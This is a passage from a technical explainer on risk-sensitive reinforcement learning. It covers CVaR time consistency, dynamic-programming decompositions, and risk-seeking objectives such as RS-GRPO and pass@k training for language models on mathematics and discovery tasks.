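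If the agent reaches the good state and applies α = 0.75 again, the worst three-quarters of the gamble include all the 8s and half of the 16s. Their average is (0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 16) / 0.75 = 10.67. The agent prefers to gamble, so it abandons its plan. This lowers its CVaR, measured from the start, from 3.33 to 2.67.

Time consistency means that the best plan at the start is still the best when its later steps arrive. The agent's choices lack this property because the original plan implies a different level in each state. All of the bad state lies in the worst three-quarters of outcomes, so its level is 1. Only half of the good state does, so its level is 0.5. At that level the gamble is worth 8, so the agent keeps to the certain 10. The two levels average 0.75, as they must. To follow the original plan, the agent therefore has to become more cautious after good luck and risk-neutral after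 bad luck.

The switch is reasonable if α describes the agent's attitude to whatever lies ahead, because an agent in the good state no longer has any reason to consider the bad one. But if a designer chose α to protect the whole return, the switch defeats that purpose.

### Fixed, precommitted and nested CVaR

Gagne and Dayan call an agent fixed if it applies the same α to its remaining return in every state, like the agent that switched to the gamble. A precommitted agent finds the plan with the highest CVaR at the start and follows it. This is static risk, a risk measure applied once to the whole return. A nested agent applies CVaR at every step to the next reward plus the value of the next state, which already includes the risk of later steps:

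V(s) = max over a of CVaR_α[r + V(s′)]

Their first example has two decisions and uses α = 0.1. The agent can accept a certain loss of 4 or take a chance that gives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second state. There it can take 0 for certain or gamble on 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Visits to the second state make up the worst tenth of outcomes, so the precommitted agent judges that state by its mean and plans to take the gamble, which averages 0.7. The fixed agent makes the same plan, but when it reaches the second state it applies α = 0.1 again, values the gamble at −2 and takes the 0.

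The nested agent also takes the 0, but an unlikely later loss can change its first choice. Gagne and Dayan add a loss of 5 that occurs only if three further events go wrong after the second state, each with probability 0.1. At the start, the chance of this loss is 1 in 10,000. If the agent otherwise takes the safe option, the added loss lowers the static CVaR by only 0.005. In the nested calculation, however, the worst tenth at each step contains only the next bad event, so the value of −5 passes back to the start unchanged. The nested agent therefore accepts the certain loss of 4.

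The three forms also behaved differently in a simulated grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and receives a reward of 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling off the bottom. Any move can push it down a row, and moves to the right do so twice as often as moves to the left. At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent heads right from every square, even in the bottom row. The fixed agent also starts by moving right but turns back once it has slipped down a row. The nested agent leaves on the left immediately. At much higher or lower α, the forms behave more alike, because at α = 1 they all maximize the mean and as α approaches 0 they all optimize only the worst case.

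The precommitted agent's behaviour in the bottom row is hard to accept in some applications. An agent that started there with α = 0.18 would head left, but the precommitted agent continues because it is already in one of the worst outcomes of its original plan. Similarly, a dosing policy that protects against the worst 5% of a treatment's outcomes could become almost risk-neutral for a patient who is already doing badly. Nested risk avoids this by applying the same risk level in every state.

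The drawback of nested risk is that its value is hard to interpret. One play of option B, which pays 12 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0, has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5. A nested agent therefore values 100 plays in a row at 0 and would rather have a guaranteed total of 1, even though the static CVaR of the 100 plays is about 552. Nesting doesn't always make an agent more cautious. In the coin example, the nested agent chooses to gamble. It values the good state at 10.67 and the whole problem at 3.56, which is more than the static CVaR of either plan. Neither 0 nor 3.56 is the average of the worst total rewards the agent could get in that problem.

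Still, nested measures have a strong claim to consistency. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that apply a static measure repeatedly. The proof concerns rules that rank the options ahead without information about the rest of the plan. The precommitted agent also keeps its plan, but its level in a state depends on the rest of the plan, including states it did not reach. If the bad state in the coin example paid 20 instead of 0, the level in the other state would be 1 instead of 0.5.

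Without discounting, applying the entropic value at every step gives the same value as applying it once to the total return, so there is no need to choose between static and nested risk. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, cite a result by Kupper and Schachermayer that, among convex risk measures based only on the return distribution, only the entropic value and its two limiting cases, the mean and the worst case, have this property.

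### Adjusting the level, and where the method fails

One way to compute a precommitted plan is to add the risk level to the state and update it after each step. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proposed such a method in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, and many later papers adopted it. The method is attractive because the risk level always lies between 0 and 1, but Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can choose the wrong policy, however finely it divides that range.

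The method starts from a correct formula by Pflug and Pichler. If the next state is s with probability p(s), the CVaR of a fixed policy is:

CVaR_α(G) = min over w of Σ w(s) × CVaR at level αw(s)/p(s) of the return from s

The weight w(s) is the share of the worst outcomes that lies in state s. The weights sum to 1, and each can be at most p(s)/α so that no level exceeds 1. In the coin example, the plan to take the certain 10 has weights of 2/3 for the bad state and 1/3 for the good one. The levels are 1 and 0.5, respectively, and the value is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 10 = 3.33.

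Chow and his co-authors also used the formula to choose a policy. Their method finds the best action for every state and level, then minimizes over the weights. This gives the right answer in the coin example but not in general. Hau and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally likely states and α = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can take 0 or accept a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it gets 10. A plan to take the 0 has a CVaR of 0. A plan to gamble has a CVaR of −14, because the worst half of outcomes contains all the losses of 50 and some of the 10s. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the method gives 4.

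The error comes from the order of the choices. The weights act like the choices of an opponent who decides how much of the tail lies in each state. In the correct calculation, the agent commits to an action first. The opponent then puts the whole tail in the first state if the agent takes the 0, and 40% of it there if the agent gambles. In the faulty calculation, the agent chooses after seeing the weights. If the whole tail lies in the first state, it gambles for a mean of 40. If 40% lies there, it takes the 0 and gets an average of 6 across both states. The opponent minimizes the agent's value by putting 60% there, which gives 4. No policy achieves this value, because a real agent must act without knowing the weights.

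Responding to the weights can only help the agent, so the method can overstate the CVaR but never understate it, and overstating is the more dangerous error for a safety measure. At the opponent's 60%, both actions in the first state have the same value, so the calculation does not rule out the gamble, which has a CVaR of −14. Gagne and Dayan used this method with 21 levels to compute the precommitted policy in their grid, so that policy may not be the best one. Their example with two decisions is unaffected because it has few enough plans to check by hand.

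Hau and colleagues also examined quantiles and EVaR, the cautious substitute for CVaR. They found that an earlier EVaR formula by Ni and Lai is wrong even for a fixed policy. They corrected it, but the correct version still fails when used to choose a policy. Adjusting the level does work for quantiles, because the formula for a quantile takes a maximum over the weights instead of a minimum, and the order of two maximizations does not matter. A backward recursion that also tracks the level can therefore maximize the median return, which an ordinary one cannot do.

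### Remembering the running total

A reliable way to maximize static CVaR is to add the running total of reward to the state. Moghimi and Ku describe how Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott did this in 2011 by writing CVaR as:

CVaR_α(G) = max over b of (b − (1/α) E[max(b − G, 0)])

Here b is a target, and max(b − G, 0) is the amount by which the return G falls short of it. For a given b, the agent minimizes the expected value of this shortfall, which an ordinary recursion can do if the state includes the distance to the target. After each reward r, the target for the remaining return becomes (b − r)/γ. The algorithm solves the problem for every starting target and selects the one with the highest value. Choosing the policy and choosing the target are both maximizations, so doing them in either order gives the same result.

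In the coin example, the best target is 10. The agent falls short by 10 in the bad state. In the good state, the certain option never falls short, while the gamble falls short by 2 half the time. The agent therefore plans to take the certain 10 and has no reason to switch when it reaches the good state. Its average shortfall is 5, and the formula gives 10 − 5/0.75 = 3.33.

In *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bastani, Shen and colleagues extend the idea to all objectives that are weighted averages of quantiles. They prove that the best policy needs only the current state, the time step and the running total of rewards. Since the total can take any value, they round the reward at each step, which makes the problem finite but large. For 100 time steps with rewards between 0 and 1, keeping the loss from rounding at or below 1 requires rounding to multiples of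 0.01, which gives about 10,000 possible totals for each original state.

They also give a regret bound that contains the factor 1/α. At α = 0.05, achieving the same guarantee as for the mean takes 400 times as many episodes. This multiple does not grow exponentially with the length of the task, whereas the bound for the entropic value does. The result assumes that a separate algorithm can compute the best policy for any given model of the environment.

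More recent work applies the running total to other objectives. A 2025 framework by Pires and co-authors, described in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026), calls this total the stock and learns a return distribution for each combination of state and stock. It can optimize objectives that rank options the same way after each is mixed with a common third option, or after all returns are multiplied by γ. CVaR fails the mixing condition, but the expected shortfall below a fixed target satisfies it. *Decoupling Time and Risk* removes the scaling condition by letting the policy depend on the time step. The framework can then also optimize the entropic value and a trade-off between mean and variance, and it can use any discount function that never increases over time.

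One such function is hyperbolic discounting, under which an agent may prefer $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow, but $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365. Such an agent can abandon its own plans, as a fixed CVaR agent can. On 50 Atari video games, Moghimi and colleagues compared a consistent agent, which optimizes its preferences from the start, with one that restarts its discounting at every step. The consistent agent did better in 39 of the games, with a median improvement of 18%. It kept a significant advantage even when the other agent also knew the time. These results show that consistency can matter in complex tasks, but the inconsistency removed in this study came from discounting, not from attitudes to risk.

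### Mixing several levels

A weakness of static CVaR is that it ignores everything above the tail. Suppose the good state in the coin example offered another gamble, with even chances of 10 and 1,000. A plan to take this gamble would have a CVaR of 3.33, the same as a plan to take the certain 10, so the agent would be indifferent between them. An agent that has already reached its target is likewise indifferent to additional reward.

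Spectral risk measures address this by averaging CVaRs at several levels. In terms of distortion functions, they are the measures whose weight on a quantile never increases from bad outcomes to good ones. For example, a measure that is half the mean and half the CVaR at α = 0.2 puts a weight of 3 on the worst fifth of outcomes and 0.5 on the rest. Putting any weight on the mean breaks ties like the one above. This also removes a problem with nested CVaR, where such ties can make some optimal plans time-inconsistent.

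Moghimi and Ku developed an algorithm for static spectral measures. It uses one target for each level in the mixture and adds the running total and the discount so far to the state. Searching all combinations of targets would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current targets and setting the targets to the matching quantiles of that policy's return distribution. The objective never gets worse, but the algorithm may stop before it finds the best policy. This can happen even in the coin example, if the agent starts with the gamble and its target at α = 0.75 is therefore 8. Neither option in the good state falls below 8, so the agent may keep gambling and never discover the target of 10.

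They use the formula with adjusted levels only to explain a finished policy, for which it is valid. If returns vary continuously, the implied level in a state is the probability that the final return will fall below the target. In one run of a trading task with α = 0.5, the target was 0.874. The level fell to 0.17 after a first profit and rose to 0.36 after a loss. At the next step it was 0.08, although the total return so far was still negative, because the agent was about to sell its shares at a good price. The level later reached 0.82 and ended at 0, when the total had passed the target. A designer can use this record to see how cautious the agent was at each point.

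In the same trading task, Moghimi and Ku compared their agent with one that applies a fixed level at every step. At α = 0.5, their agent achieved a CVaR of 0.27, compared with 0.14 for the fixed-level agent. At α = 0.2, the fixed-level agent had a slightly better CVaR (−0.17 compared with −0.21) but a lower mean return (0.40 compared with 0.56). So time inconsistency does not always worsen CVaR in practice, where errors in learning also matter.

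They then tested the agents on a simulated lunar landing with wind, which is harder to learn.

| Training objective | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, ordinary state | 32.7 | 3.8 | −24.8 |
| Mean, with running total | 27.4 | 10.2 | −8.1 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2, fixed level at every step | 18.5 | −2.7 | −18.8 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2, with running total | 22.3 | 3.4 | −13.5 |
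| Half mean, half CVaR at α = 0.2, with running total | 31.7 | 14.2 | −2.9 |

The agent trained on the mixture had the best CVaR at both levels and almost the highest mean. Training on CVaR at α = 0.2 alone gave a worse CVaR at that level than training on the mean with the same state. Moghimi and Ku attribute this partly to CVaR discarding information about good outcomes, which makes learning less reliable. But the standard deviations across training runs were between 9 and 32 points, so the ranking could change with more runs.

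## Seeking high outcomes when training language models

Favouring high returns can help when a system can make many attempts and keep only the best result. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, used the entropic value with a positive β to train language models on mathematics problems. Their method, RS-GRPO, changes one formula in GRPO, a common training algorithm.

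### One attempt or many

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a checking program gives each response a reward r, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then calculates each response's advantage, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as the reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Jiang and colleagues leave out the division because earlier work found that it introduces bias.

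Pass@1 is the probability that a single response is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent responses is. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage. If the model solves a problem with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. To estimate it, evaluators draw n responses, where n is at least k, count the number c that are correct, and calculate:

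1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain no correct response. If 2 of 16 responses are correct, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@4 is 45%.

Training on average reward reliably raises pass@1, but it can lower pass@k when k is large. Yue and co-authors reported this in 2025 for six training algorithms. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), they took it as evidence that training concentrates a model on solutions it already favours and does not add new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the pattern by polarization, in which success rates on individual problems move towards 0% or 100%. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 100% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 50%,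 while average pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%.

The model then also can't learn to solve the second problem through further training, because it no longer produces a correct answer that the algorithm could reinforce. Jiang and colleagues call this an exploration dilemma. They argue that a language model differs from a game-playing agent that starts with random moves, because the language model's earlier training has already concentrated its responses on a few approaches.

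### The risk-seeking advantage

RS-GRPO calculates the entropic value of the reward, (1/β) log E[exp(βr)], for each prompt and maximizes the average over prompts. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of its contents divided by the contents. By the same rule that gives the ordinary policy gradient, the gradient of E[exp(βr)] is the average of exp(βr) times the gradient of the response's log-probability. Each response therefore gets the weight:

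(1/β) × exp(βr) / E[exp(βr)]

Subtracting the constant 1/β from every weight leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes its estimates less noisy. With the group's mean in place of the expectation, the advantage is:

(1/β) × (exp(βr) / mean of exp(βr) − 1)

For β near 0, exp(βr) is approximately 1 + βr, and the formula becomes the reward minus the group's mean.

Jiang and colleagues used groups of 16 responses. If only one response is correct and β = 2, the mean of exp(βr) is (7.39 + 15)/16 = 1.40. The correct response gets an advantage of (7.39/1.40 − 1)/2 = 2.14, compared with 0.94 under the risk-neutral formula.

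| Correct responses out of 16 | Neutral: correct / wrong | β = 2: correct / wrong | β = 8: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 / −0.06 | 2.14 / −0.14 | 1.87 / −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.92 / −0.31 | 0.37 / −0.12 |
| 8 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 0.38 / −0.38 | 0.12 / −0.12 |
| 15 | 0.06 / −0.94 | 0.03 / −0.43 | 0.01 / −0.12 |

At β = 2, a rare success counts more than twice as much as before, and a rare failure on an easy problem counts less than half as much. The sum of absolute advantages, which shows how strongly a prompt influences training, is largest at a success rate of 50% for the neutral formula and at about 27% for β = 2. If all 16 responses are wrong, every advantage is 0 for any β, so the method cannot learn from a problem until the model solves it at least once.

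The original GRPO already had part of this emphasis on rare successes. With the division by the standard deviation, a lone correct response gets an advantage of 3.87 and each of eight correct responses gets 1.00, a ratio of about 4. The ratio is 1.9 without the division and 5.6 for RS-GRPO at β = 2. But the original formula also gives −3.87 to a lone wrong response, so it emphasizes rare failures as much as rare successes.

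### Escaping a mediocre solution

To show how an agent trained on average reward can get stuck at a suboptimal reward, Jiang and colleagues used a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one action and receives its reward. The bandit had 100 actions with fixed rewards. The highest reward was 1.0, but the policy started concentrated on a lower peak with a reward of 0.6. It stayed at 0.6 with β = 0 and with other values below 4, but reached 1.0 with β of 4 or more.

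Three lemmas about a single update explain the result. As a smaller example, suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities of 1%, 90% and 9%. The mean reward is 0.55, so the best action has an advantage of 0.45 and the middle one only 0.05. However, the lemmas assume a softmax policy, in which each action's score changes in proportion to its advantage times its current probability. The middle action's score therefore rises ten times as much as the best action's. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the best action becomes less likely even though its reward is above average.

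| β | Change in log-probability of the best action, per unit of learning rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.032 |
| 2 | −0.012 |
| 4 | +0.003 |
| 8 | +0.039 |
| 16 | +0.097 |
| 32 | +0.056 |

The first lemma states that the neutral update can lower the probability of the best action whenever some other action has a reward between the worst and the best. The second lemma states that a large enough β always raises that probability. The proof gives a sufficient value of (1/Δ) log(1/π\*), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards and π\* is the current probability of the best action. This value is 11.5 in the example, although β = 4 is already enough.

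The third lemma shows that when β is too large, learning continues in the right direction but more slowly. The ratio exp(βr) / E[exp(βr)] for the best action cannot exceed 1/π\*, which is 100 here. Once the ratio is close to that limit, raising β further barely increases it, but the factor 1/β keeps shrinking the update.

The lemmas assume an exact update over all actions. In practice the agent has to sample the best action first, and in this example a batch of 16 would contain it only about 15% of the time. More seriously, the first lemma needs a reward between the best and the worst, while the mathematics experiments used only 0 and 1. With only these two rewards, a small risk-neutral update on a single prompt already raises the total probability of a correct answer. The trap in the bandit therefore has no direct counterpart in the mathematics experiments, and their gains must come mainly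 from the greater weight on hard prompts.

### Results on mathematics

The paper names five models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, although it also refers to six. Jiang and colleagues tested the models on six sets of competition-style problems: MATH500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the February 2024 and 2025 HMMT, and the 2025 CMIMC. The table gives averages over the six sets, in per cent, for RS-GRPO with β = 2.

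| Model and training data | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, RS-GRPO | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, deepmath103k | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, deepmath103k | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dapo17k | 24.5 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math12k | 23.7 | 24.8 | 41.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, math12k | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

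Pass@32 rose in every row, and pass@1 rose in all but the first. Some individual scores fell, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on MATH500, which dropped from 80.2% to 78.1%. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO had reduced average pass@32 from 27.9% to 21.0%, and RS-GRPO recovered only part of such losses. On MATH500, the model's pass@32 was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after RS-GRPO.

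The claim that RS-GRPO finds new solutions is based on performance curves for up to 1,024 attempts, from models trained with β = 8 instead of 2. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, GRPO did worse than the untrained model beyond 256 attempts, while RS-GRPO still did better. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, RS-GRPO did not beat the untrained model when the number of attempts was high. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from the starting point in these cases.

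High pass@k is also weak evidence of new reasoning when answers are easy to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. RS-GRPO increased the number of different answers per problem, which raises the chance of both a lucky guess and a new line of reasoning. A measure that also checks the intermediate steps would distinguish between them. Guessing has less effect on the results at 32 attempts, but five of the six sets have only 30 or 40 problems, so solving one more problem raises the score on such a set by about 3 points.

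The change in success rates fits the weights in the formula. Jiang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO and with RS-GRPO. They found that 8% of problems were never solved under GRPO but were solved in up to 40% of attempts under RS-GRPO, while 3% showed the reverse. Another 3% were always solved under GRPO but solved in between 60% and 100% of attempts under RS-GRPO, and 1% showed the reverse. The RS-GRPO model could solve more problems but made occasional mistakes on simple ones, which explains why pass@1 improved less than pass@32.

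They recommend β = 2 as a compromise, because models trained with higher values solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average training reward rose more slowly. They also tried starting with a high β and reducing it, switching to the risk-neutral objective partway through, and using a higher β for harder prompts. None of these gave a better pass@1 than a constant β of 2.

### Randomness that the model controls

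A risk-seeking agent normally accepts a lower average reward for a chance at a large one, as when it chooses option C over option B. The randomness in those options comes from the environment, and the agent cannot remove it. In the mathematics experiments, however, the same response to the same prompt always earns the same reward, so rewards for a given prompt vary only because the model samples different responses. A model that always gave a correct response would have the highest possible objective at every β. A positive β therefore changes how training proceeds without changing which responses are best.

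With right-or-wrong rewards, the attitude to risk does not even change how the objective ranks policies on a single prompt. *Follow the Winners* (2026) points out that the expected value of any utility function is then a linear function of the success probability p. If the utility of a correct answer is higher, a greater p is always better. For RS-GRPO, the value of a prompt is:

(1/β) log(1 + p(exp(β) − 1))

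The effect of β appears only when the algorithm averages this value over prompts. At β = 2, a model that always solves one problem and never solves another scores 0.50, while a model that solves each half the time scores 0.72. The risk-neutral objective gives both models 0.50. The other objective, though called risk-seeking, thus scores moderate success on every problem higher than certain success on some and failure on others.

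This changes if rewards themselves are random, as when a model controls a trading program or a robot, or when a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. A response that succeeds by luck then receives extra weight, and if rewards vary in size, the model can learn to prefer actions with a wide spread of outcomes. A positive β is safest when the reward is accurate and repeatable. It has little to do with whether a model recommends cautious or risky choices to a user, which depends on what the model learns about such choices from its training prompts and rewards.

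### Training for pass@k directly

If a developer plans to sample k responses and keep one that passes a check, an obvious objective is pass@k itself. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show that its gradient for one prompt is the pass@1 gradient times k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. RS-GRPO also multiplies the pass@1 gradient by a weight that falls as p rises:

(exp(β) − 1) / (β(1 + p(exp(β) − 1)))

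A third option is to maximize the logarithm of p, as in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This objective has a weight of 1/p. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its gradient as the sum of the pass@k gradients for all k, each divided by k. For very large β, the RS-GRPO weight approaches 1/(βp), so RS-GRPO differs from this option only in the size of the update.

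| Success rate on the prompt | Pass@1 | RS-GRPO, β = 2 | Pass@4 | Log of success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1 | 2.28 | 3.30 | 16 |
| 8/16 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 15/16 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.001 | 1.07 |

Pass@4 training gives almost no weight to problems that the model usually solves. *RSPO* (2025), an earlier method that also seeks high outcomes, treats further training on them as redundant. A model that solves a problem 50% of the time will fail all of ten attempts less than once in a thousand times. Neglecting such problems is reasonable if users get ten attempts and a reliable check, but not if they see a single answer.

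Training for pass@k can make pass@1 worse, although the two gradients point the same way on every prompt. Barakat and colleagues trace this to interference between prompts that share the same model parameters. Suppose a change in the parameters raises the success rate on an easy problem (p = 0.9) by two points and lowers it on a hard one (p = 0.1) by one point. Pass@1 training makes the change because the average rises. Pass@4 training multiplies the gain by 0.004 and the loss by 2.9, so it moves the parameters in the opposite direction and pass@1 falls. RS-GRPO at β = 2 uses weights of 0.47 and 1.95 and would also lower pass@1 here, since twice 0.47 is less than 1.95. Its weight for one prompt is at most exp(β), or 7.4, times its weight for another, so it takes stronger interference to lower pass@1 than under pass@4 training.

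The comparisons by Jiang and colleagues fit this account. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on deepmath103k, RS-GRPO reached an average pass@32 of 48.3% and a pass@1 of 28.6%. A pass@k method by Mahdavi and co-authors scored 51.0% and 26.2%, and a method by Chen and co-authors scored 49.8% and 26.3%. On the smaller Qwen model, both methods came within a point of RS-GRPO on each measure. RS-GRPO is therefore better described as a compromise between success on one attempt and success on many than as the best method for many attempts.

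Jiang and colleagues attribute RS-GRPO's advantage in pass@1 to a training signal that does not disappear on easy prompts. If at least 13 of 16 responses are correct, every group of k = 4 contains a correct one, so several pass@k methods provide no training signal for that prompt. RS-GRPO still gives a wrong response a weight of −0.43 when the other 15 are correct.

Results also depend on how the gradient is estimated. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derived a gradient estimate for pass@k that is correct on average and gives some credit to wrong responses. With 16 responses, one of them correct, and k = 4, the correct response gets 0.25 and each wrong one 0.05. When Jiang and colleagues tested this method on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached an average pass@1 of 16.7%, compared with 21.4% for GRPO. They attribute this to the lack of negative weights,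 which they say made the model's responses lose variety quickly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose advantage averages zero, to make this kind of training more stable. The low score may therefore be due more to the version of the estimator tested than to the pass@k objective.

### When only the best attempt counts

In some tasks, the user wants one excellent solution and has no further use for the policy that found it. In *Deep symbolic regression*, Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to write formulas that fit a set of data. They called the mismatch between training for average reward and seeking one excellent formula "the expectation problem". Their objective is the mean reward of the best fraction ε of samples, the mirror image of CVaR. In each batch, the algorithm finds the reward threshold for the top fraction,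 discards the samples below it, and weights each remaining sample by how far its reward exceeds the threshold.

On 12 benchmark formulas, with 100 runs for each, their method recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of runs, compared with 46.7% for the same network trained on average reward. For √x, the rates were 96% and 5%, even though the network trained on average reward had the higher mean reward at the end. A method that imitates the best samples found so far reached 75.2% overall. Much of the gain therefore comes from concentrating on good samples, whichever of the two methods is used.

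The top-fraction rule does not suit right-or-wrong rewards. If the share of correct responses is above ε, the threshold is 1, no response exceeds it, and all weights are 0. The exponential formula avoids this by comparing each reward with an average of the whole group. Petersen and colleagues also tested their method with random noise in the reward, and it remained stable. But the noise had the same spread for every candidate formula, so the test did not show whether the method would favour one with a more variable reward.

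*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applied the exponential objective to scientific and engineering problems. Its method, TTT-Discover, continues to train a language model on the problem the model is trying to solve. The method generates 512 attempts at each of 50 training steps and returns the best one, at a cost of about $500 per problem. The rewards are continuous, such as the inverse of a program's running time. Cutting a record from 2,000 to 1,900 microseconds might require a breakthrough but hardly changes the average reward.

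They found a constant β hard to set. A large value made early training unstable, and a small one left almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny. So they raise β separately for each group of attempts until the relative entropy between the exponential weights and equal weights reaches log 2, which is as uneven as splitting all the weight equally among half of the attempts. With β set this way, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't affect training, so the designer doesn't need to match β to the units of the reward.

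The method improved the best known upper bound in Erdős' minimum overlap problem, a question in number theory, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also produced a program for an operation used in protein-structure prediction that ran faster than any human entry in a competition. It did not beat the best known result on a second competition program or on one of two autocorrelation inequalities. Tests on the first program separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the search, which starts new attempts from good earlier solutions.

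| Training objective | Starts from earlier solutions | Best running time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adjusted β | yes | 1,203 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | yes | 1,986 |
| No training | yes | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adjusted β | no | 5,274 |
| Average reward | no | 5,329 |
| No training | no | 5,352 |

The best human program took 1,371 microseconds. Seeking high outcomes helped considerably when the model could build on earlier solutions, but hardly at all when it started from scratch each time. The comparison is also the closest thing to an independent test of the constant β = 2 that Jiang and colleagues recommend. The constant beat average reward but not the adjusted β. In Jiang and colleagues' own experiments, adjusting β had not helped. The difference may come from the rewards, since right-or-wrong scores stay on the same scale throughout training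 and improvements in running time do not. The table covers one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could improve the weaker versions.

Later work suggests that a risk-seeking objective does not produce enough exploration by itself. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) adds a bonus for attempts about which the model is uncertain. The stated reason is that training on expected reward penalizes variance, though expected reward does not depend on variance and TTT-Discover already replaces it with the exponential objective. But even that objective can only reinforce the best of what the model produces. *CURIO* (2026) adds a curiosity reward to the same kind of training. Its programs were more varied than those of TTT-Discover at every stage shown for two mathematical problems. On five mathematical objectives, its average results over three runs were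 better than those of a matched version trained on task reward alone.

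## Storing separately trained policies for different risk levels

Most of the methods described so far fix the attitude to risk before training, so each trained policy has only one. The simplest way to offer several is to train and store a separate policy for each risk level, then choose one when the agent has to act. In *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998) trained an early set of such policies for stock trading. Their learning rule weights good and bad surprises differently, and researchers at DeepMind later developed a smooth version of it.

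### Learning more from disappointments

Neuneier and Mihatsch modified Q-learning so that the size of the move from an estimate v towards a new result x depends on whether the result is better or worse than expected:

v ← v + η(1 − κ)(x − v) if x is above v

v ← v + η(1 + κ)(x − v) if x is below v

Here η is the learning rate and κ is a number between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the agent risk-averse and a negative one makes it risk-seeking, the opposite of the convention for β. In a task with several steps, x is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

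The estimate settles where the upward and downward moves balance. For option B, this happens when (1 − κ)(12 − v) = (1 + κ)v, so v = 6(1 − κ). The same calculation for the three options from the first section gives:

| Option | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0 | κ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5 for sure | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B: 12 with probability 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| C: 20 with probability 0.25 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The agent takes A if κ is above 1/6 and C if κ is below −1/3. Multiplying all rewards by ten does not change these thresholds, so, unlike with β, a designer does not have to match κ to the units of the reward.

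Because the rule applies its weights at every step, it produces a nested risk measure. At κ = 0.5, the agent values two plays of option B at 3 + 3 = 6. Applying the same weights once to the total of both plays would give 8. The same κ therefore makes the agent more cautious in a long task than in a short one, and it has no simple interpretation in terms of the final return.

When the agent stores its estimates in a table, the rule converges for every κ strictly between −1 and 1, under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. As κ approaches 1, the policy's worst-case result approaches the best worst-case result that any policy can achieve. Learning slows as κ approaches either extreme because the guaranteed progress per update is proportional to 1 − |κ|. At κ = 0.9, this progress is a tenth of the risk-neutral amount unless the designer raises the learning rate.

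In the trading task, the agent decided at each step whether to hold a stock or cash. The artificial stock price tended to rise, but the higher it got, the more likely it was to crash. Switching from cash to stock cost a fee. Neuneier and Mihatsch trained separate policies on 2,000 price points. With κ = 0.3, the agent became more reluctant to buy but did not sell sooner. With κ = 0.8, it also became more cautious about stock it already held. With κ = 0.9, it invested in only five of the possible situations. The worst-case policy never invested, because the price could always fall.

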